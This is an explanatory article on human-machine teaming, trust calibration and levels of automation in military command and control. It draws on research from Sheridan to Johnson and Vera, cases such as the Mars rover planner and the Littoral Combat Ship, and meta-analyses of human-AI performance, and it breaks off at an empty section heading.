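# Human-machine teaming and trust in military command and control

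## Command and control, networked forces and machine teammates: the basic terms

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems a commander uses to direct forces. For most of its history, people made the judgments and the systems carried their messages. Software now makes proposals too, by marking vehicles in drone video, labeling aircraft on a radar screen as friendly or hostile, and drafting plans for a commander to choose from. Human-machine teaming means designing people and machines to do joint work in which each adjusts to the other, and armed forces increasingly want to build their new software this way. Trust then becomes important because an officer who acts on a machine's proposal can rarely check all of it first.

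### From a sensor report to an order

In an invented example, a drone films three vehicles under trees beside a road. An analyst watching the video judges that they are rocket launchers and reports the place, the time and the identification. At brigade headquarters, the intelligence staff compare the report with others and plot the launchers on a shared map. The operations staff work out which units can reach them, check where friendly troops and civilians are, and prepare courses of action (COAs), the candidate plans from which the commander chooses. One COA uses artillery, another aircraft, and a third keeps the drone overhead to see where the vehicles go. The commander picks the artillery and gives the order. The battery fires, the drone films the result, and the process starts again.

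No one in this example sees the whole operation. The commander has not watched the video, and the gunners have little more than a grid reference and an order. In *Power to the Edge*, Alberts and Hayes (2003) sort the elements of C2 into four domains. The drone and the guns belong to the physical domain, and the report and the map belong to the information domain. The cognitive domain covers what the analyst and the commander take the report to mean. The social domain covers who may give orders to whom and how the staffs work together.

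Alberts and Hayes cite the official US definition, which makes control part of command. They also report a sharper distinction by researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as the structures and processes devised by command to enable it and manage risk. By these definitions, software can be part of control but cannot be part of command.

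How much a headquarters decides for its units has varied widely. Alberts and Hayes count six approaches that militaries used successfully in the 20th century. At the centralized end, the headquarters issues detailed orders on a fixed schedule, as the Soviet army did in the Second World War and as the US Air Force still did in 2003 with its tasking order for aircraft, which ran on a 72-hour cycle. At the decentralized end, the commander sets a mission, supplies the means and leaves the rest to subordinates. General Douglas MacArthur reportedly gave his air commander in the Pacific a single order, to keep the Japanese air forces out of his way. Alberts and Hayes found that the best approach depended on how fast the fighting moved, how good communications were, and how competent the subordinates were.

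John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described the chain from sensor to order as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In the launcher case, the drone video is the observation. Orientation is interpreting the video, which depends on experience, training and expectation. Choosing artillery is the decision, and firing it is the action. The results become the next observation. Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. This argument is a large part of the case for decision software. But Boyd gave orientation the most weight, and a headquarters that rushes it to save time may issue a bad order.

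### Networked forces

The gunners in the example fire at a target that only a distant drone has seen. Such arrangements are the core of network-centric warfare (NCW), the doctrine that linking dispersed forces through shared information makes them faster and more effective. Alberts, Garstka and Stein (1999), in *Network Centric Warfare*, contrast it with an older "platform-centric" way of fighting, in which a ship, tank or aircraft relied mostly on its own sensors. They argue that networking the sensors, decision makers and "shooters" gives them all a shared awareness of the situation, and that this lets commanders decide faster and units act at a higher tempo, which gives the force more combat power and makes it harder to destroy.

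Alberts and colleagues described network-centric warfare (NCW) as "more about networking than networks". They argued that radios and computers achieve little unless doctrine, organization and training change with them. Their example was the Battle of Britain, where radar proved decisive together with the changes in command and control that it made possible. They described NCW in 1999 as "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality" and said nobody knew whether a networked force might be more vulnerable.

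A network also gives each person more to read. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, list information overload first among ten human problems that NCW would have to solve. They cite an experiment in which operators supervised simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. Performance and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) were markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos. The operators ran out of capacity even though they only planned and supervised, and did not steer the missiles.

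The most ambitious claim for networked forces is that they can self-synchronize, meaning that lower-level units coordinate themselves using shared information and the commander's intent, without waiting for orders. Alberts and Hayes answer the fear that this would end in chaos with four conditions. The force needs a clear and consistent understanding of command intent, high-quality information and shared situation awareness, competence at every level, and trust "in the information, subordinates, superiors, peers, and equipment". They write that nobody should assume a force ought to work this way where these conditions are missing.

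Their example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Fleets customarily sailed in parallel lines and traded broadsides, which favoured the heavier French and Spanish ships. Admiral Nelson planned instead to sail straight at the enemy line, break it, and turn the battle into separate fights between ships, where British seamanship and quicker gunnery would be an advantage. He discussed the plan with his captains in a series of meetings aboard the flagship. They could hardly communicate once the shooting started, yet several times a British ship came to another's aid by attacking its larger opponent from the opposite side. The French and Spanish lost about 20 ships, and the British lost none.

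Trafalgar illustrates the first three conditions better than the last. When Alberts and Hayes apply their list to the battle, they mention trust between commanders but not trust in information and equipment. Captains who could see the enemy line for themselves needed less of that trust than gunners firing on a drone's report. Shared understanding also does not guarantee shared motives, since two commanders who both know that one tanker aircraft is free may each want it. Alberts and Hayes say that units should at least have exercised together successfully across the range of missions they will face. For units without that history, Alberts and Hayes suggest a headquarters that keeps the power to intervene. They think central control may be preferable in a crisis that could lead to war.

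The human half of this remains in current doctrine. Mission command is the US practice of stating an intent and leaving the method to subordinates. In their guidance on it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to build a climate of trust and share their intent and the wider context, so that subordinates are free to exercise "disciplined initiative".

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share the remote control of underwater vehicles. Their report introduced a ten-step scale that engineers still use to describe how a person and a computer divide a task. The usual modern version is as follows.

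| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
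| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person |

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. In the launcher case, software might collect and sort the video almost unaided, flag likely launchers for the analyst to confirm, offer the commander three courses of action, and have no part in the firing.

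According to Cummings and colleagues, operators with too much automation lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, and then struggle to take over when the machine faces something it wasn't designed to handle. With too little automation, they are overloaded under time pressure and inconsistent from one case to the next.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5 a person must approve each action, which engineers call management by consent and others call having a human "in the loop". At level 6 the machine acts unless the person intervenes, which is called management by exception, or having a human "on the loop". The US Patriot air-defence missile has both modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, Cummings and colleagues report, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. If the operator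 is busy, confused or unsure and does nothing, the missile launches only in automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues write that crews typically left Patriot in automatic, and they connect that mode with the system's attacks on friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war.

The scale assumes a person supervising a machine. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps of their own, have led some officers to look for a different relationship. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the Pentagon should treat agents as subordinates. In this view, commanders should qualify agents on real missions, give them intent, and own all the risk, because nobody can punish an agent that fails. Nichols is a cyber officer in the US Air Force, but the argument draws on a hobby network of agents at home, and the pilot units Nichols proposes would not use kinetic force. According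 to Nichols, a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". A machine teammate differs from a subordinate because teammates adapt to each other, while a subordinate adapts mainly to the commander.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

In everyday speech, "trust" can also mean reliability or reliance. Suppose an officer on a warship uses software that labels radar tracks as civilian or military. The software is right 95% of the time over open ocean and 70% of the time near a busy coast. Those figures are its reliability, which is how often a machine is right at a stated task under stated conditions. Trust is the officer's expectation that someone or something outside the officer's control will act predictably and in the officer's favour. Nicole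 Blatt's "operational trust", a term for networked forces, extends this to everyone and everything in an operation. Reliance is what the officer does with the label, regardless of how the officer feels about it.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. An officer who has seen a week of accurate labels at sea and keeps accepting every label as the ship nears the coast is misusing the system. Disuse would be ignoring the labels even in mid-ocean because of a bad mistake near the coast. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people working with it.

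John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), described the remedy as calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the machine's actual reliability rather than staying at a constant, moderate level. An officer with calibrated trust would rely on the labels in mid-ocean but look for a flight plan or a radio call before acting on a label near the coast.

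Lee and See also held that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An officer who has little trust in the software may still follow it when 15 seconds remain and there is no other source of information, while one who trusts it completely may check every label because the rules require it. Cummings and colleagues quote a passage, written after the Patriot incidents of 2003, in which the US Army described its soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system. That phrase describes the crews' conduct but does not establish whether they trusted the system or had no other information to use.

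### Use by US forces in late 2026

American forces now use such software on a large scale. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that fuses data and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The war with Iran began between those months, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. A wider Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and every command in the service could then use the system, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

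Not all of these people choose targets. Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial chatbots, has even more users but is further removed from command. Of the department's 3 million personnel, 1.7 million had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day, for back-office work and other tasks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Another official statement in the same week gave a higher figure (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

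These numbers count users and strikes, not errors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the Pentagon's AI office had a new name, SIO, and experts were urging it to tell the public more about its work.

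## Why dependence between people and machines is the case for teaming

A headquarters that uses software to draft plans still needs officers to set the goals, supply what the software lacks and judge the result. The case for machine teammates starts from this dependence. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that automation rarely removes the need for people, and that more capable machines need more coordination with people. Engineers should therefore build the ability to coordinate into the machine from the start.

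### What automation leaves for people to do

Johnson and Vera's first premise is that machines seldom replace people, although replacement can look like an obvious improvement because people cost money, get tired and make mistakes. An airliner can fly most of its route without help, and some can land themselves, but the pilots still settle the flight plan, decide whether conditions suit an automatic landing, take off, taxi and talk to air traffic control.

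Pilots also catch problems. By a common estimate, human error plays a part in more than 80% of airline accidents, but that figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. Johnson and Vera cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. They write that if even one in ten thousand of those situations could have ended in an accident, there would be accidents every day. That rate is their assumption, and nobody knows how many of the aircraft would have landed safely without help. Still, counting only accidents clearly understates what pilots contribute.

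The second premise is that more capable machines need more coordination. The first Roomba robot vacuum bumped around a room at random. The later 980 model maps the room and plans a route, and its app shows the owner which areas are clean, reports when the job is finished and lets the owner set a schedule. More advanced airliners usually require longer pilot training than earlier models. Johnson and Vera also point to the "autonomy paradox", a 2011 argument by Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone that the Pentagon's investments in autonomy had raised its operating costs. A likely reason is that a more capable machine makes more choices, which somebody else has to anticipate, check or work around.

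This tendency has clear exceptions. Antilock brakes, which Johnson and Vera count among the successes of automation, require almost nothing of the driver. They do one narrow job, and a driver who stamps on the pedal clearly wants to stop. Few jobs in command are as narrow or as clear. Software that plans air strikes depends on facts that other units hold and on goals that the commander may revise during the day, so engineers cannot isolate it from the staff as they can isolate a brake controller from the driver.

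Johnson and Vera conclude from the two premises that designers should concentrate on interdependence, meaning the relationships through which team members manage their dependence on one another. They compare a solo with a duet. The notes may be the same, but duet players must also follow each other, and a failure by either one spoils the piece. Some interdependent relationships are required, as when a route planner cannot start without a weather report. Others are optional but valuable, such as a warning that the chosen road floods in spring. Both kinds work only if the receiver can accept what the other side provides. An officer's warning about the road is useless to a planner that has no way to accept it, and a crew in combat cannot add that feature if the engineers left it out.

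### State, structure, skills and strategy

Johnson and Vera divide what a team member needs into four parts, the "4S". State is the current situation, including the condition of the team. Structure is how tasks and roles fit together. Skills are what each member can do alone, plus the means of coordinating with others. Strategy is the judgment of when and how to use those means. Each part takes a different form at each stage of a system's life.

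| | Design | Planning before the mission | During the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Default assumptions about what each member knows or needs to know | Corrections to those assumptions for the case at hand | Regular updates that keep everyone's picture the same |
| Structure | The possible ways to divide work and roles | Choice of members, first roles, order of tasks and fallback plans | Changes of role and continuous replanning |
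| Skills | Individual abilities, and the means of sending and reading signals | Expected ability in the expected conditions; agreement on a first plan | Abilities that vary with conditions; coordination and calibration of trust |
| Strategy | Rules for choosing among skills | Standard procedures, agreements and norms | Negotiation and adjustment as events unfold |

Suppose software searches drone video for rocket launchers and an analyst checks what it finds. The analyst has already dismissed one vehicle as a farm truck. That decision is now part of the team's state, and software with no record of it will keep flagging the truck.

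Johnson and Vera borrow their account of structure from the organization theorist James Thompson. In pooled work, members contribute separately, as when two drones search different roads. In sequential work, one member's output is another's input, as when the analyst's identification goes to the staff who plan a strike. In reciprocal work, each member's output is the other's input, as when the drone films the strike and the film changes what the analyst looks for next. Levels of automation, such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, belong under structure in this scheme. They describe who decides and who acts, but not whether either side knows what the other is doing.

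Strategy would include deciding whether to interrupt the analyst with a doubtful sighting. Johnson and Vera complain that most machines send whatever their engineers chose in advance, regardless of what the person is doing. They also think the dependencies in the work should determine what engineers build, but that engineers usually build the automation first and let its abilities dictate how people must deal with it.

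The coordinating skills are observability, predictability and directability. Observability is how clearly others can see a member's relevant status and knowledge. The software might show that its latest video is 20 minutes old. Predictability is whether others can predict a member's actions well enough to plan around them. For example, the analyst should know in advance when the drone will leave to refuel. Directability is the ability to influence others and to accept their influence. This influence can range from a direct order, such as telling the software to ignore the northern road, to a hint or a warning.

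All three work in both directions. A machine should also be able to observe the people it works with, and Johnson and Vera judged in 2019 that machines did this poorly. Their example of a modest success is the phone, which is much more useful when it has its owner's position and heading.

These skills also affect trust. Johnson and Vera think people drift towards blind trust or outright distrust because machines often have "invisible incompetence", limits that the user cannot see. Observability and predictability give the user evidence of those limits, and displaying the machine's confidence is one attempt to provide it. Directability makes relying on a machine less risky because the person can quickly stop or redirect it.

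For engineers, the framework is a checklist. It does not measure how much observability is enough, and Johnson and Vera report no experiment comparing a team designed this way with one designed differently. Their evidence is a set of cases, and they describe a NASA scheduling program in the most detail.

### The Mars rover planner

In 2002 NASA's Ames Research Center supplied an AI planning system for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory entered the day's activities and their constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a button marked "Plan All". The system returned the schedule that fitted the most science into the available power, time and other resources.

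The engineers nearly threw out the scheduling software before the rovers landed. According to Johnson and Vera, its optimizer rearranged so much that people could hardly modify or validate the result, and the engineers nicknamed the optimizer "the blender". The scientists also had constraints they could not express in the form the software required, so a schedule it rated as optimal could still violate those constraints.

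NASA brought in specialists in human-computer interaction, and the engineers asked them for a way to pin an activity in place. The specialists added one, but after watching the planning process they realized that pins did not address the engineers' real complaint, which was that the software kept moving everything around. So the specialists and the AI team developed a new algorithm that optimized the overall plan while disturbing the user's placements as little as possible.

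In simplified terms, the three approaches differ in how they treat the start times the engineers chose. Let u be the start time the engineers gave an activity and x its start time in the finished plan. The first planner chose every x to get the most science and ignored u. A pin forces x = u for one activity. The final version looks for a good plan that keeps the sum of |x − u| over all activities small. Suppose the engineers put a photograph at 10:00 and it clashes with a radio session that ends at 10:20. The first planner might have moved the photograph to mid-afternoon, along with many other activities. A pin would hold it at 10:00 and leave someone to resolve the clash. The final version would move it to 10:20.

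Engineers then produced plans much faster than they had expected. NASA used the planner again for the Phoenix lander, the Mars Science Laboratory and crew schedules on the International Space Station, where an astronaut tried it in 2017 to plan the crew's own day. Repeated use by people who had almost rejected the first version is good evidence that the change mattered. But the account comes from an insider, Vera, who led work on mission software for the same rovers. It gives no figures for planning time or for any science lost by leaving the engineers' placements alone.

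The case also applies to military planning. If a staff changes one line of a course of action and the planner returns an entirely new plan, the staff has to check all of it again. A planner that makes the smallest workable change lets the staff concentrate on what changed. The case also shows that a better display is sometimes not enough, since the solution here was to change the optimizer's mathematics.

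### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) is Johnson and Vera's example of what happens when designers neglect dependence. The Navy wanted a small warship for coastal waters that could almost sail itself, leaving a small crew free for the mission. Johnson and Vera report that the ship needed about 55 sailors, fairly close to the target of 45 and about a third of a frigate's crew. But the crew trained for 18 months instead of the usual six. Only sailors in the fifth of the nine enlisted grades or higher could run the ship, and their average age was 30, compared with 21 on other ships. An LCS achieved about a third of a frigate's operational and mission goals, so by this account its output was only proportional to its crew size.

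Reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, show that the crew grew beyond the early plan. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010) describes a plan for 78 people: a core crew of 40 to run the ship, 23 for its aircraft and typically 15 for the mission equipment. The Navy added ten sailors to the core crew for the first overseas deployment, by USS *Freedom* to Singapore in 2013, and then made the increase permanent, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014). After a review in 2016, the Navy merged the core and mission crews into a single crew of about 70, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022). That is far fewer than the roughly 170 sailors on a frigate, but well above the 55 in the earlier plan for those two crews.

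GAO's findings support Johnson and Vera's training figure. In 2010, GAO looked at a sample of LCS posts and found that sailors needed an average of 484 days of training, or about 16 months, before they joined a crew, significantly more than for comparable posts on other ships. By 2014, GAO put the whole training pipeline at about two years.

GAO's account of the Singapore deployment supports the first premise better than Johnson and Vera's own numbers do. Even with ten more sailors, the crews slept about six hours a day against a Navy standard of eight. Sailors who had come to operate the mission equipment stood watches and repaired engines. Contractors sailed with the ship, and members of the engineering department told GAO that the ship could not have got under way without them. Every 25 days the ship returned to port for five days of maintenance, and the Navy flew in about 30 more contractors,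 some of whom the sailors had to teach because they were new to the ship. Much of the work the Navy had taken from the crew had moved to other people. The Navy's estimate for operating and supporting 35 ships over 25 years rose from $38 billion in 2011 to more than $60 billion in 2018, in constant dollars.

The claim about a third of a frigate's mission goals is harder to support, and Johnson and Vera cite no source for it. In 2022 GAO reported more broadly that the fleet had not demonstrated the capabilities it needed for its missions. The problems it named were the ship's ability to defend itself, the failure rate of essential equipment and delays to the mission equipment.

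Those causes weaken the lesson Johnson and Vera draw. Mechanical problems cut *Freedom*'s time at sea, and engine failures in 2016 prompted the Navy's review, yet Johnson and Vera write that the ship's troubles did not come from automation failing to perform as promised. Even software that worked very well with sailors would not have repaired an engine or finished a late mine-hunting system. The LCS is strong evidence that designers underestimate how much people do, but it tells us little about what better coordination between sailors and software would have achieved.

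### An argument with a long history

Johnson and Vera took most of their ideas from earlier work. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004) started from how people work together. They argued that joint work rests on a "basic compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and keep coordination from breaking down. Their challenges for machines include being predictable and directable, making status and intentions obvious, reading the signals of others, negotiating goals and helping to manage attention. They also asked every team member to help limit the effort of coordinating, which implies that more communication is not always better.

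Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned this into a design procedure in *Coactive Design*. The designer breaks a job into small tasks, lists the abilities each task requires, and asks which team member could perform it and which others could help. Wherever help is necessary or useful, the designer works out what the members must be able to observe, predict and direct. For example, if software finds vehicles well in the open but badly under trees, where an analyst does better, the display needs to mark the sightings under trees and the analyst needs a way to correct them. The definition of interdependence in *No AI Is an Island* comes from this work.

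Several researchers thought that Johnson and Vera had made an old argument sound new. In *The Case for Teamwork*, a letter to the magazine that had published the article, Cohen, Grosz and colleagues (2019) wrote that they and many others had been making the case for three decades. They listed formal theories of shared plans and joint intentions from 1988 onwards, and working programs built on them. In a reply printed with the letter, Johnson and Vera agreed that the research was not new but complained that engineers who built real systems still neglected it. They described their article as "a call to those who still do not get it".

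The exchange settles who came first, but it is awkward for both sides. If researchers had theories and working programs by the 1990s and engineers still ignored them in 2019, then either the engineers were missing something valuable or the benefits were smaller than the theorists believed. Two of Johnson and Vera's own examples have since counted against their argument.

### Chess and self-driving cars since 2019

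In freestyle chess, players may consult computers, books and other people. Johnson and Vera wrote that such teams, often called centaurs, sometimes let average players beat grandmasters. The best-known case is a 2005 tournament that two American amateurs won with the help of three computers. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any human that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may still use programs, most games at the highest level now end in draws. Mixed teams had an advantage only while each side could find things that the other missed.

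The second example compared Tesla with Waymo, Google's self-driving car company. Tesla built its driver assistance around a person at the wheel, who could set the following distance and influence lane changes, while Waymo set out to eliminate the driver. Johnson and Vera thought it telling that Tesla had been selling cars for years while Waymo had no commercial product. They calculated that self-driving cars were 10 to 100 times worse than people. In the best company's cars, a safety driver had to prevent an accident about once every 50,000 miles, while human drivers had about one injury accident every 1.5 million miles.

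Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. According to its published records, its cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the car to monitor the driving. Waymo, which designed its cars to replace the driver, reached driverless service first, so the comparison no longer supports the conclusion Johnson and Vera drew from it.

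The evidence supports their first premise better than their prediction. Waymo removed the driver but still depends on people. Remote staff advise a car when it meets a situation it cannot resolve, and other people clean, charge and recover the cars. Chess supports the premise less well, because nobody has to define winning for a chess program. In military planning, however, the goals come from people, can change in the middle of an operation and may conflict with one another.

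### Whether people and AI do better together

Johnson and Vera expected a well-designed combination of people and AI to outperform either one alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested how often that happens by pooling 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

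The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
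| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Results in the 2024 analysis varied widely around the averages. When people chose among fixed options, the combination performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it performed better by 0.19, but this rested on only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better than people.

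Two tasks from one experiment show how this can happen. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

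Some arithmetic on the hotel reviews supports this. A review is either fake or genuine, so when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 48% of reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those cases. Always deferring to the AI would score 73%. The combined score of 69% means that people chose the right answer in only about 60% of the disagreements, assuming they kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed. Perfect choices would have scored 88%, well above the AI alone, but people could not reliably tell which answer was right.

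These results are uncomfortable for command and control because picking a COA from a list and deciding whether a radar track is hostile are both choices among fixed options, the kind of task where the losses occurred. As AI improves, it will also become the stronger partner in more tasks. On accuracy alone, this weakens the case for keeping a person in such decisions.

Yet few of these experiments tested teaming as Johnson and Vera describe it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. For most of the decision tasks, person and machine each worked out a complete answer. Only three experiments assigned each side separate parts of the job in advance, and their gain of 0.22 is far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, which has more evidence on this point, when people and AI divided the labour, the combination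 did better both against people alone and against the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this result is exploratory, since studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

The experiments gave people little chance to learn, either. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and did not tell people whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. Results averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, though neither figure differed reliably from zero.

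The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss of 0.31, while explanations with feedback were associated with an uncertain gain of 0.30. Plausibly, an explanation helps only people who can find out whether it was any good. But no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues could only compare results across studies, and other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

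The choice of comparison also matters. The experimenters knew whether the person or the AI was better because they had the right answers. A commander often does not know whether the analyst or the software is more accurate today, in this terrain, against an enemy who is trying to deceive both. Vaccaro and colleagues consider people alone a suitable comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Armed forces that require human approval, for reasons set out in official policy, are in that position, and AI helped in both analyses when the comparison was with people alone. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. A person who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if they prevent the rare mistake that kills civilians.

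The evidence supports part of Johnson and Vera's case. People remain necessary in most complex work, and a design that ignores them will cost more than it promises. But putting a person and a capable AI on the same decision does not by itself make them decide better than the AI alone.

### Tool or teammate

Some critics accept much of this design advice but reject the word "teammate". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools under human control. He thinks talk of teammates obscures the fact that people are responsible for what a system does. It also encourages engineers to imitate human colleagues instead of using what computers do differently, such as drawing on many sensors at once or showing data on a wall-sized display.

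Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, makes a similar objection in *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM: "When we say 'partner', we anthropomorphize AI and that's a mistake". He says that people need to consider a human colleague's feelings, but that only an AI's answers matter. He would treat those answers as valuable input and check them. He thinks AI has had too much influence on criminal sentencing, for example, while some doctors have dismissed it too readily.

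Supporters of teaming in the same article ask for something more limited than a full team. Karen Panetta, an engineer at Tufts University, calls partnership with AI essential but wants someone to verify its decisions and a human to make every diagnosis. Kartik Talamadupula, whose company sells software for workforces that mix people and AI, thinks AI would need more autonomy to be a true team member and that such teams are still far off.

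Johnson and Vera have a good reply to the charge of anthropomorphism. Their definition requires that people can see what the machine is doing, foresee what it will do and change it, all of which an engineer can test. It does not require feelings, friendship or loyalty. A control panel with these properties would also satisfy Shneiderman. Calling the machine a "tool", however, encourages designers to think that their job ends when the device works, an assumption that caused the LCS crews to lose sleep.

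The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. Unlike software, a human teammate who misidentifies a target can explain the decision to an inquiry and be punished for it. This is also why Nichols wants commanders to own all the risk of their AI agents. Soldiers trust one another partly because they share the danger and expect loyalty in return, and an operator has neither of these reasons to trust a program. For military use, then, "teammate" is a defensible description of how the work fits together, but it is misleading about who is responsible for the result.

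Language models have made the confusion more likely. In 2019 Johnson and Vera could still say that digital assistants avoided real dialogue, because they matched one request to one response. Current models hold long conversations and generate clarifying questions and reasons for their suggestions. But Etzioni warns that an AI's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer. An officer who reads a fluent justification for a target may believe that it shows the machine's reasoning, but the justification is another output that needs to be checked.

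## How defence institutions argue for human-machine teaming

Johnson and Vera recommend teaming as a better way to design machines, but defence ministries have further reasons for wanting it. They hope to decide faster than an opponent, get more force from fewer people, keep fighting when communications fail, and keep human judgement over killing. Official documents tend to present these aims together, although wanting faster decisions is a reason to remove the person whose judgement the ministries hope to keep.

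### The Third Offset Strategy

The Pentagon took up the idea in its Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014. An offset is a way to deter a great power without matching the size of its forces. In the Department of War's *Reagan Defense Forum*, a transcript from November 2015, Deputy Secretary Robert Work, the strategy's main advocate, described two earlier offsets. The first, in the 1950s, relied on tactical nuclear weapons to deter an attack on Western Europe, and the second, which began in 1975, relied on precision-guided weapons. Work argued that the United States now needed a third because an opponent might have as many guided weapons and be fighting close to its own territory.

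Work's "big idea", human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, had five parts. Learning machines would respond to attacks that happen too fast for people to counter, such as cyberattacks or missiles flying at six times the speed of sound. In human-machine collaboration, computers would help people make better decisions faster, as the F-35 fighter does by combining sensor data and displaying the result in the pilot's helmet. In assisted operations, soldiers would use wearable electronics. Combat teaming would pair crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones. The fifth part was autonomous weapons.

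The conflict between speed and judgement was there from the start. A missile at six times the speed of sound covers about 2 km a second. If radar picks it up 100 km away, the crew has about 50 seconds. That may be enough time to approve a launch, but not to investigate much. Work's other examples left more time for a person to think. According to *Restoring the asymmetry* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Work told an audience in 2016 that the aim was to enhance and accelerate human control of forces, not replace it.

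Work also argued that people were America's main advantage. He reasoned that if an authoritarian rival copied the American way of organizing, its armed forces and eventually its society would have to change, which would make war less likely. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) make a related case for Britain and the United States, whose forces already trust junior people to use their initiative.

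This was a forecast, and Work himself said that the strategy "basically hypothesizes" a new era of collaboration, according to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). One prediction was that within ten years the first through a breach in enemy defences should be a robot. Eight years later, the US Army was still in the early stages of working out how to mix robots and soldiers in one formation, according to *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023).

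### Four arguments and their assumptions

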